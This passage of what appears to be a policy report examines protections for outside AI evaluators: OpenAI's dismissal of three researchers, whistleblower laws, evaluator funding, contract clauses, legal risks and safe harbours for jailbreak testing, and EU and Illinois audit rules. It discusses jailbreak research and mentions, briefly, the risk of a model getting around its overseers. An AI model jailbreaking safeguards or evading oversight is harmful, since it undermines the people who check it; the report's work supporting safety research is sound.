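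The three made their case in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied being the source of the leak and said it had damaged their own work on limiting such designs. They also said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They made three recommendations:

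1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from it.
2. It should not make its models any harder to monitor.
3. It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

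Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included speaking to METR, and that he used Signal to speak to Greenblatt. They disagree about whether the three broke clear rules and whether their safety work contributed to the decision. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The timing fits both explanations. A company looking for a leak would question staff who had been talking to an outsider about the same subject, and disappearing messages would make it harder to clear them. But a company that wanted to remove three critics could also use a leak as an excuse. OpenAI could have made its case more convincing by giving each of the three a written explanation, even if it kept the details from the public.

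When OpenAI said that the problem went "beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, it implied that this work was part of the problem. Whatever the motive, other employees could reasonably conclude that they may lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator in the wrong way, even if speaking to evaluators is their job. Korbak said former colleagues had told the group that they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone with an interest in the dispute, but some OpenAI employees have very likely become more careful.

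OpenAI did not cut off METR, although the three had feared it might. It included METR in the November agreements, though the dismissed researchers objected that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. METR declined to comment on the dismissals and has since hired Greenblatt.

The new agreements set clearer rules for contact with staff, as the letter had asked, but also restricted it. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer can't warn Apollo about a manager without OpenAI finding out, whereas a worker at an American nuclear plant can approach an inspector privately.

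### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing to a government or within their own company. Few address employees who speak to a private evaluator, or the evaluator itself.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier companies who work on serious safety risks |
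| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees, and possibly contractors |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Employees and contractors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors |

SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this threshold as too high. An engineer who had foreseen the attack on Hugging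 Face might have struggled to show that it came close to the threshold.

The law also protects these employees' reports only if they go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. If an engineer tells both METR and the attorney general about a fault, the company may not punish the engineer for the report to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not protect the conversation with METR, which is not one of the listed recipients. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators from retaliation either.

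Korbak and Balesni might therefore have a better claim under SB 53 for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI than for anything they told outsiders. They would have to show that protected reports contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Its obvious defence would be its claim that they mishandled sensitive information, but it would have to support that claim with evidence it has not made public.

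The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create the first federal protections specifically for people who work on AI. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. This matters because many of the risks that worry AI safety researchers don't involve illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues note that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

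It is unclear how far the bill would protect people who do not work directly for the company. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as covering independent contractors. But Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced in June 2026. Even if Congress adopts the broader wording, an evaluator with an unpaid access agreement may not count as a contractor. A METR researcher working at Anthropic is employed by METR, so if Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, the researcher might have no employment claim.

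Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties and could return, but that is too uncertain to rely on when signing an evaluation contract.

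The EU's whistleblower directive comes closest to protecting outside evaluators. It protects people who report a breach they learned of through their work, including self-employed people and contractors' staff, and it can also protect organisations connected with them. The retaliation it forbids includes loss of business and the early cancellation of a contract for services. Each member state must pass its own laws to achieve the directive's aims, so the details vary by country.

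Suppose a Harrow researcher working in Paris reports a breach of the AI Act to the authorities, and the company then cancels Harrow's contract. Once the researcher shows that harm followed the report, the court should presume retaliation, and the company has to prove it had a proper reason for cancelling. Otherwise, Harrow would have to prove the company's motive, which is usually the hardest part of such a case.

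The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, so it may not protect someone who reports that a model is dangerous but legal. It protects people who go straight to the public only in some circumstances, such as when danger is imminent. It is also unclear whether it applies to a British evaluator working on an American company's computers in San Francisco. However, the directive lets a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel, and the company could in principle give this role to its evaluator. An employee in Europe who reported a breach to the evaluator would then be using an official channel.

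### What company policies promise

Companies have their own rules against retaliation. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. It also runs an anonymous reporting line and says that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, called this policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier company, but its assessment is undated and may be out of date.

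But a company interprets and applies its own policy. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, so by its account the October dismissals were consistent with the policy. The researchers say they were following OpenAI's rules at the time. The policy cannot settle this disagreement without an outside body to decide who is right.

OpenAI's earlier record gives some reason for doubt. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The same year it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both cases help explain why many outsiders were quick to believe the researchers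 dismissed in 2026, though neither proves anything about those dismissals.

### Who pays the evaluator

A company can retaliate more easily if the evaluator needs its money. METR refuses payment from frontier companies but still uses their computing credits. If a company stopped providing credits halfway through an investigation like the one at OpenAI, METR would have to find a large sum or stop much of its work.

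AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Google's model in a secure enclave, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts computing credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Credits are less tempting than cash because evaluators can't pay salaries with them, but they can still affect which companies an evaluator is willing to offend. It would help if contracts treated the computing power for an evaluation as part of the access and fixed the amount, and if evaluators refused general gifts of credits.

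Anthropic's paid agreement with Accenture for Faculty's work is at the other extreme. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A critical report could put the rest of this relationship at risk as well as Anthropic's fees, which Accenture is large enough to survive without. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but readers have no way to judge how much this risk affects what they write. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for funding evaluators are not settled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

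The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite this case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Charitable funding avoids such ties, but donations can be unpredictable, and donors may have strong views about which risks matter. Koivula and Tlaie also argue that donations are too small to support evaluation on the scale required.

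Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $20 million for a company that spends $40 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for evaluators and rotate them between companies. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

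A pooled fund weakens the link between a report and the evaluator's income. Suppose five companies each pay in $20 million, and one leaves in anger after a report by the evaluator Harrow. The fund loses 20% of its income. If it spreads the cut evenly, a $1 million grant to Harrow falls to $800,000. Under a direct contract with that company, Harrow would have lost the full $1 million. A reserve could cover the $200,000 difference for a year or two.

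However, a voluntary fund can't force the angry company to keep paying, and the fund may hesitate to support an evaluator who drives contributors away. It also can't make the company give Harrow access, and without access Harrow can't do the evaluation, even with a grant.

Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested pooled funding and a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". Under this rule, a company would pay a standard fee and an independent body would choose the evaluator. The company could object to a candidate with a real conflict of interest, but it could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. This would also largely prevent it from punishing an evaluator by choosing a rival. However, it is hard to find someone with the authority to choose, because a company can ignore a private body whose choice it dislikes. Brundage is most confident that evaluators should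 adopt an explicit policy now, before they gradually come to rely on money from the companies they audit.

Evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. Many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies and may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work there later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A negotiator should ask whether any cooling-off period is meant to protect the company's secrets, by barring evaluators from moving to a rival's project, or to protect the evaluation from bias, by barring them from taking a job at the company.

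### Clauses that help, and what they leave open

A fixed term should last long enough for the evaluator to publish at least one unwelcome report and stay on afterward. Harrow might sign for 24 months and plan reports in months 8 and 20. If the company dislikes the first report, it can't drop Harrow for another 16 months without breaking the contract. To protect the second report, the contract could require the company to decide on renewal in month 16, before it has seen the draft. The company could still guess from Harrow's questions that the report would be unfavorable.

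A contract that lists the grounds for termination makes it harder for a company to invent one. The grounds might include a serious security breach, deliberate disclosure of secrets, or a hidden conflict of interest. The company should have to identify in writing the information involved, the date and the rule, and an independent referee should decide whether the ground applies. Otherwise "mishandling sensitive information" could mean anything from leaking a model's design to using the wrong messaging app. But people who handle secrets every day make small mistakes, and a company could start looking for them after it sees a critical draft. The contract should therefore allow Harrow to correct a minor breach before the company can end the work.

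The evaluator also needs protected contacts, employees whom the company names in the contract and promises not to punish for speaking to the evaluator in good faith. The clause should specify which messaging apps they may use, whether messages may disappear, and which subjects they may not discuss. A page of such rules might have spared Korbak much of his trouble. The contract should also give the employees themselves the right to enforce the promise, since Harrow may have left by the time one of them loses their job.

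A long list of protected contacts protects staff better than a short one. If Harrow publishes a fact that only five contacts knew, each will come under suspicion, but sixty would be harder to question. The list should not stop other employees from speaking to Harrow, or those left off it will be worse off than before. Even a good clause won't prevent all retaliation, because a manager can give a protected employee dull work or a poor review, and the pattern may take years to become clear.

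The agreement needs separate terms for payment and lawsuits. If the company pays, it can deposit the full fee with a third party on the first day, with payments that depend on finishing the work and not on its conclusions. It can also promise not to sue over honest mistakes and limit the damages it can claim for careless ones. Harrow would still worry about the next contract, and others could still sue, such as a customer whose data Harrow exposed.

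Finally, the company can promise to notify the board committee that oversees safety at least 14 days before it ends the evaluation, narrows the scope or dismisses a protected contact. In an emergency, the company could suspend access at once and notify the committee within 48 hours. The three researchers at OpenAI wrote to its safety committee only after they had lost their jobs. Under this clause, the committee could ask for the evidence before the decision took effect. Privacy law may limit what the company can tell Harrow about an employee, so the contract should let the employee write to the committee directly. The committee may still side with management, and it can only object to a dismissal unless the contract gives it the power to stop one.

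## Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

Researchers who test a released AI model through an ordinary account have no evaluation contract to protect them. The company can close their accounts, and in the United States it may be able to sue them under laws that Congress wrote to stop hacking and copyright piracy.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

To open an account, a researcher has to accept terms of service that often forbid the prompts needed for safety testing. Many tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Others test whether a model will produce hate speech or instructions for a crime.

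In a March 2024 proposal, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The proposal omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons for them.

In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

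OpenAI's enforcement, by contrast, was often lax. Even so, Longpre and colleagues thought uncertainty about how companies would react was leading some researchers to choose tamer subjects, such as text instead of images. Their evidence came from informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it probably understates how many gave up.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding one's authorized access. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a program or command. Prosecutors can bring charges under the CFAA, and companies can sue.

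Since a chatbot runs on the company's computers, every prompt accesses one. An account holder has permission to be there, but it is less clear whether breaking the terms of service exceeds that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for a bribe had not broken this part of the law, because he was entitled to use the database. This helps a researcher who only types prompts that the company dislikes, but the court left open whether limits in a contract or policy could also restrict permission.

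A lawsuit can do harm even if the researcher would eventually win. MIT students planned to describe a weakness in Boston's transit cards at a hacking conference. The transit authority sued them under the CFAA, and a judge issued an emergency order barring the talk. The conference was over by the time another judge lifted the order.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen points out that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies from suing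 researchers.

### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. AI companies' software is also copyrighted, and researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as getting around such a measure. In 2023, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI.

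The Librarian of Congress, who grants such exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, refused this one in 2024. The reason for the refusal was good news for researchers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to three common techniques when researchers use them alone:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
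- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

A court does not have to follow the Copyright Office's reading, so an exemption would have protected researchers more firmly. Still, a company that sued over a jailbreak would have to explain why the Office was wrong. Researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security probably still violate section 1201, and the decision did not settle whether any of the three techniques violates the CFAA. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

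### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that shields researchers from penalties if they follow stated rules of good-faith testing. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises voluntarily.

The first was a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research, to treat it as authorised under the CFAA, and to make no claim under section 1201. It would also waive its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

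The second was a technical safe harbour, because legal protection doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the results could hurt its interests. It would offer an open appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

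In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covered, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting services or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The proposal drew on a review of policies at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Where companies offered legal protection, it mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues saw as the most important thing to change.

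OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the wording left its limits unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, and some of its authors then took the case to policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research through an implied threat of bans. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by several of the same authors, said that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

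### Could criminals use the same excuse?

A company might object that a criminal could jailbreak a model to get instructions for a weapon and, if caught, claim to be a researcher running a safety test.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbour would depend on what people did, not on whether they call themselves researchers. If a dispute arose, a court could compare the person's conduct with the published rules. Someone who kept the flaw secret, sold it or used it to hurt someone would have broken those rules and would get no protection. Someone who produced illegal material, such as certain images, could still be prosecuted, because a company cannot waive criminal law.

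This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which always happen after the testing, but less so for account bans. A company that sees a stranger extracting instructions for a pathogen has to decide quickly whether to cut off the account, and a finding of bad faith six months later would come too late to stop the stranger from getting the instructions.

Longpre and colleagues suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, giving their names, affiliations, topics and dates. A company could suspend an unregistered account as usual. If it suspended a registered one, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

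Registration would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, but it would also exclude some honest people. One suggested test is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, and an artist working alone, like Southen, might fail it. A company could partly solve this by letting a university or nonprofit vouch for outsiders.

### What companies promise now

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal but don't include its promises about accounts.

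Under HackerOne's rules, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. But companies must opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas new programmes get the older one for security research by default. Adopting the AI safe harbour also doesn't change which targets a programme lets researchers test, so a company could display the AI badge while leaving its main model off the list.

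HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, and the disclosure programme it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026) had the older safe harbour. Anthropic replaced that programme with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. HackerOne's May record for the bounty showed neither the older safe harbour nor the new one. The blank entries might be an oversight, but Anthropic's published rules for the bounty still protect only people who act in good faith "in our sole determination".

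Those rules also put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which was still on its website in July 2026. Anthropic invites people to report such problems by email, but does not clearly promise legal protection to those who look for them.

As of November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd offered no payment for jailbreaks but promised a safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed the policy. This is the better promise for an uninvited researcher, but it is not entirely clear, because the same policy limited testing to systems in scope and declared problems with a model's responses "strictly out of scope".

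Both companies pay for some jailbreaks, but under conditions they set. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, and gives accepted applicants free access for authorised testing. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A private OpenAI programme on biological risks offers up to $50,000. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty, which covers attacks that hijack AI agents but generally excludes jailbreaks.

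| Programme | Jailbreaks | Legal protection | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Unpaid | Promised for model research that follows the policy | After OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Out of scope | Promised for research on security flaws, if Anthropic accepts that it was in good faith | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
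| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Paid, for accepted applicants | Testing is authorised | Only with Anthropic's consent |

### One test, step by step

A pharmacist in Ohio who works alone and has no agreement with the developer of a popular chatbot might want to know whether clever phrasing can get the chatbot to recommend dangerous doses of painkillers.

1. Opening an account. The pharmacist signs up under a real name and pays for a subscription, so the access is authorised. But the pharmacist has now accepted terms that may forbid the rest of the test.
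2. Asking plain questions. This is ordinary use, and neither law is a realistic threat.
3. Trying jailbreaks. The Copyright Office's reading gives the pharmacist a good defence under section 1201. A CFAA claim looks weak after *Van Buren* but is still possible, and the pharmacist may have broken the contract. OpenAI's safe harbour would probably apply if the pharmacist followed its policy. Anthropic's probably would not.
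4. Getting around the usage limit. The pharmacist writes a script to send 5,000 prompts overnight. Section 1201 is again unlikely to apply, but the script could breach rules against disrupting the service. Sending 250 prompts a day would take 20 days and be much easier to defend.
5. Seeing somebody else's data. The chatbot reveals another customer's name and prescriptions. This is a security flaw, so either company's safe harbour could apply if the pharmacist stops at once, reports it and keeps no copy. A pharmacist who collects ten more examples to make the article stronger will probably lose that protection.
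6. Losing the account. The company suspends the pharmacist for the jailbreaks. A promise not to sue does not restore the account. Opening another would not by itself violate section 1201, but the company could now argue under the CFAA that it had told the pharmacist to stay out. An appeal is slower but safer.
7. Publishing. The pharmacist reports the jailbreak on 1 March. Under the 2024 proposal, a 90-day confidentiality period would end on 30 May whether or not the company had replied. OpenAI only aims to give permission by then, so a pharmacist who published on 31 May without it could lose the safe harbour. At Anthropic, the pharmacist would probably have no safe harbour for the jailbreak to lose, but could still lose the account.

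The pharmacist would face a further risk if the chatbot were part of a pharmacy chain's app. The AI company can waive its own claims but not the chain's, and HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The pharmacist would need the chain's permission too.

The pharmacist should start collecting evidence of good faith on the first day, because others will judge it afterwards. A written plan, a log of every prompt and a copy of each report would help. So would a dated copy of the company's policy, since companies can change their policies at any time. Anthropic applies the old version only to flaws that researchers disclosed before the change, so if the policy changed during testing, the pharmacist would have to check the new version before reporting.

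## What the law already requires of AI companies

A law can give an outside evaluator access to an AI company in two ways. It can impose a duty to hire, requiring the company to choose and hire an auditor. The company then breaks the law if no proper audit takes place. Or it can create a right to enter, letting a public authority send someone whom the company cannot legally keep out. Listed companies have a duty to hire accountants to audit their books, while American nuclear inspectors have a right to enter.

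In early December 2026, only the European Union had a law that came close to giving evaluators a right to enter AI companies. Illinois had passed a law requiring AI companies to hire outside evaluators, starting in 2028. California and New York had laws on frontier AI that did neither, and the US federal government's arrangements were all voluntary.

| Instrument | Must the company admit an evaluator? | Who chooses the evaluator? | What must the company publish? | Does the law punish interference? | From |
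|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission requests access | The Commission | Nothing about the evaluation | Yes, with fines for refusing access | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the riskiest models, if the company has signed | The company | No set report, but it may only briefly delay an evaluator's findings | Not directly | August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | It must hire an auditor and supply the necessary materials | The company | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the required audit does not take place | 1 January 2028 |
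| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | No audit results | No, but auditors can lose their registration | In stages, 2027 to 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Its safety framework | Not applicable | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | It has promised to hire an auditor | The company | Nothing | No | 31 December 2026 |
| US early-access framework | No | The government does the testing | Nothing known | No | August 2026 |
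| UK AI Security Institute | No | The institute does the testing | Nothing | No | 2023 |

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The AI Act covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 92 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose AI models such as those behind the main chatbots. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the wording of this article.

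Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate an AI model for only two reasons. The Commission may check whether a company is obeying the Act if the documents it has obtained are not enough to tell. It may also investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Together, the two texts lead to a procedure like this:

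1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with these models, consults a board of the member states. It may first ask the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision gives its reasons, the technical means of access, a deadline and the fines for refusal.
3. The Commission tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
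4. If it concludes that the company has broken the AI Act, it sends preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages.
5. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

The Commission can request the model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. This can include "all levels of access granted to employees", which is more than OpenAI gave its assessors in November. The Commission may also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so a company can't grant access and then provide too little computing power for the evaluation.

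It can require the company to switch off logging if that is needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Google and its partners, who were working by agreement, needed a secure enclave to keep the test questions hidden.

The company cannot veto the experts. It may submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert lacks independence or competence, but its objection ends an appointment only if it proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". By contrast, a government can reject an IAEA inspector without giving any reason.

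The Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. But METR and Apollo Research learned how to examine frontier companies by working under agreements with them, so the most experienced evaluators may face the most questions about their independence. Keeping copies of those agreements would help evaluators who hope to work for the Commission show that they were free to criticise the companies.

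A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can also order a company to keep a model off the European market. This is the closest that AI law comes to a nuclear regulator's power to shut down a plant. There must be initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act and a risk of serious damage, so a late reply to a request would probably not be enough.

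The power has gaps that matter in incident investigations. It covers access to models, but neither Article 92 nor the July rules mention interviews with engineers. The Commission can request documents under a separate article, but documents may not show why someone ignored a warning. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to evaluate a model it uses only internally.

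Experts also gain no right to publish. They must keep business secrets confidential, and nothing in Article 92 or the July rules requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. An expert who thought the Commission had ignored a serious finding would be in much the same position as an IAEA inspector whose Board had downplayed one.

### The Code of Practice

Private evaluators get more from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

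Under that chapter, a company must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it internally. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

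After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company picks the evaluators using criteria it has published, and may not train its models on their tests without permission.

The chapter also forbids legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must respect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless an exceptional danger justifies a longer delay.

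No other instrument in the table protects evaluators so directly. But the protection covers only people the company has accepted as evaluators, so the Ohio pharmacist testing a chatbot through an ordinary account could not count on it. The Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not for breaking the code itself. An evaluator who suffers retaliation could complain to the AI Office, but would have a stronger claim if a contract also contained the same promise.

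### The Illinois duty to hire

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

The audit duty applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer that first passes the revenue threshold in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028 and have until 31 March to hire an auditor. The law sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

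Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a company choose its auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. It is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture would count as a financial interest. A company can hire a different auditor each year.

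The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are fair for a file that could help someone steal a model's weights, but they could severely hinder an audit if a company applied them to thousands of pages of monitoring records. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to a model.

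Suppose a company hires Harrow, the hypothetical nonprofit, to check whether its staff review safety alerts within a day, as the company promises in its published framework. The company provides the written policy but refuses to share the logs. Harrow can't sue under the Act, because the version the Illinois Senate passed creates no private right of action. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

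The Act's list of offences includes failing to have the required audit done, but not withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the logs is not the audit the Act requires, but would first have to learn that the company had refused to provide them. Harrow's report must describe the information it reviewed, which could reveal the refusal, but the company sends the state a redacted copy. Harrow should therefore put the Act's words on access into its contract, so that it can enforce them itself, and reserve the right to tell the attorney general about a refusal.

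The Act allows redactions only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to meet legal requirements. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those interests allow. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish the redacted version and a high-level summary. This requirement is stronger than the terms of many private contracts, because the company can't withhold an unfavorable report entirely. But the company writes the summary, and most readers will probably read nothing else. The company can face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

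The audit tests whether the company has met the Act's risk management requirements, including whether it has followed its own framework. A company that promised to test its models for biological risks once a year, and did so, could pass even if it changed its models every month. The auditor can recommend better processes, but the company does not have to adopt them.

The Illinois law may cover a company's internal use of models more fully than the European power does. It requires the company's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, so the auditor can check what the company does about them. The law also does not count giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation as deployment. A company can therefore give evaluators early access without triggering the report it must publish at release, which removes a possible excuse for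 delay.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million about every half hour. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement mainly identifies the company and its owners, and the Act does not let the agency withhold permission to operate because of a bad audit.

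A federal law could replace these rules. Illinois may let companies comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A voluntary promise to the White House is unlikely to qualify.

### California and New York

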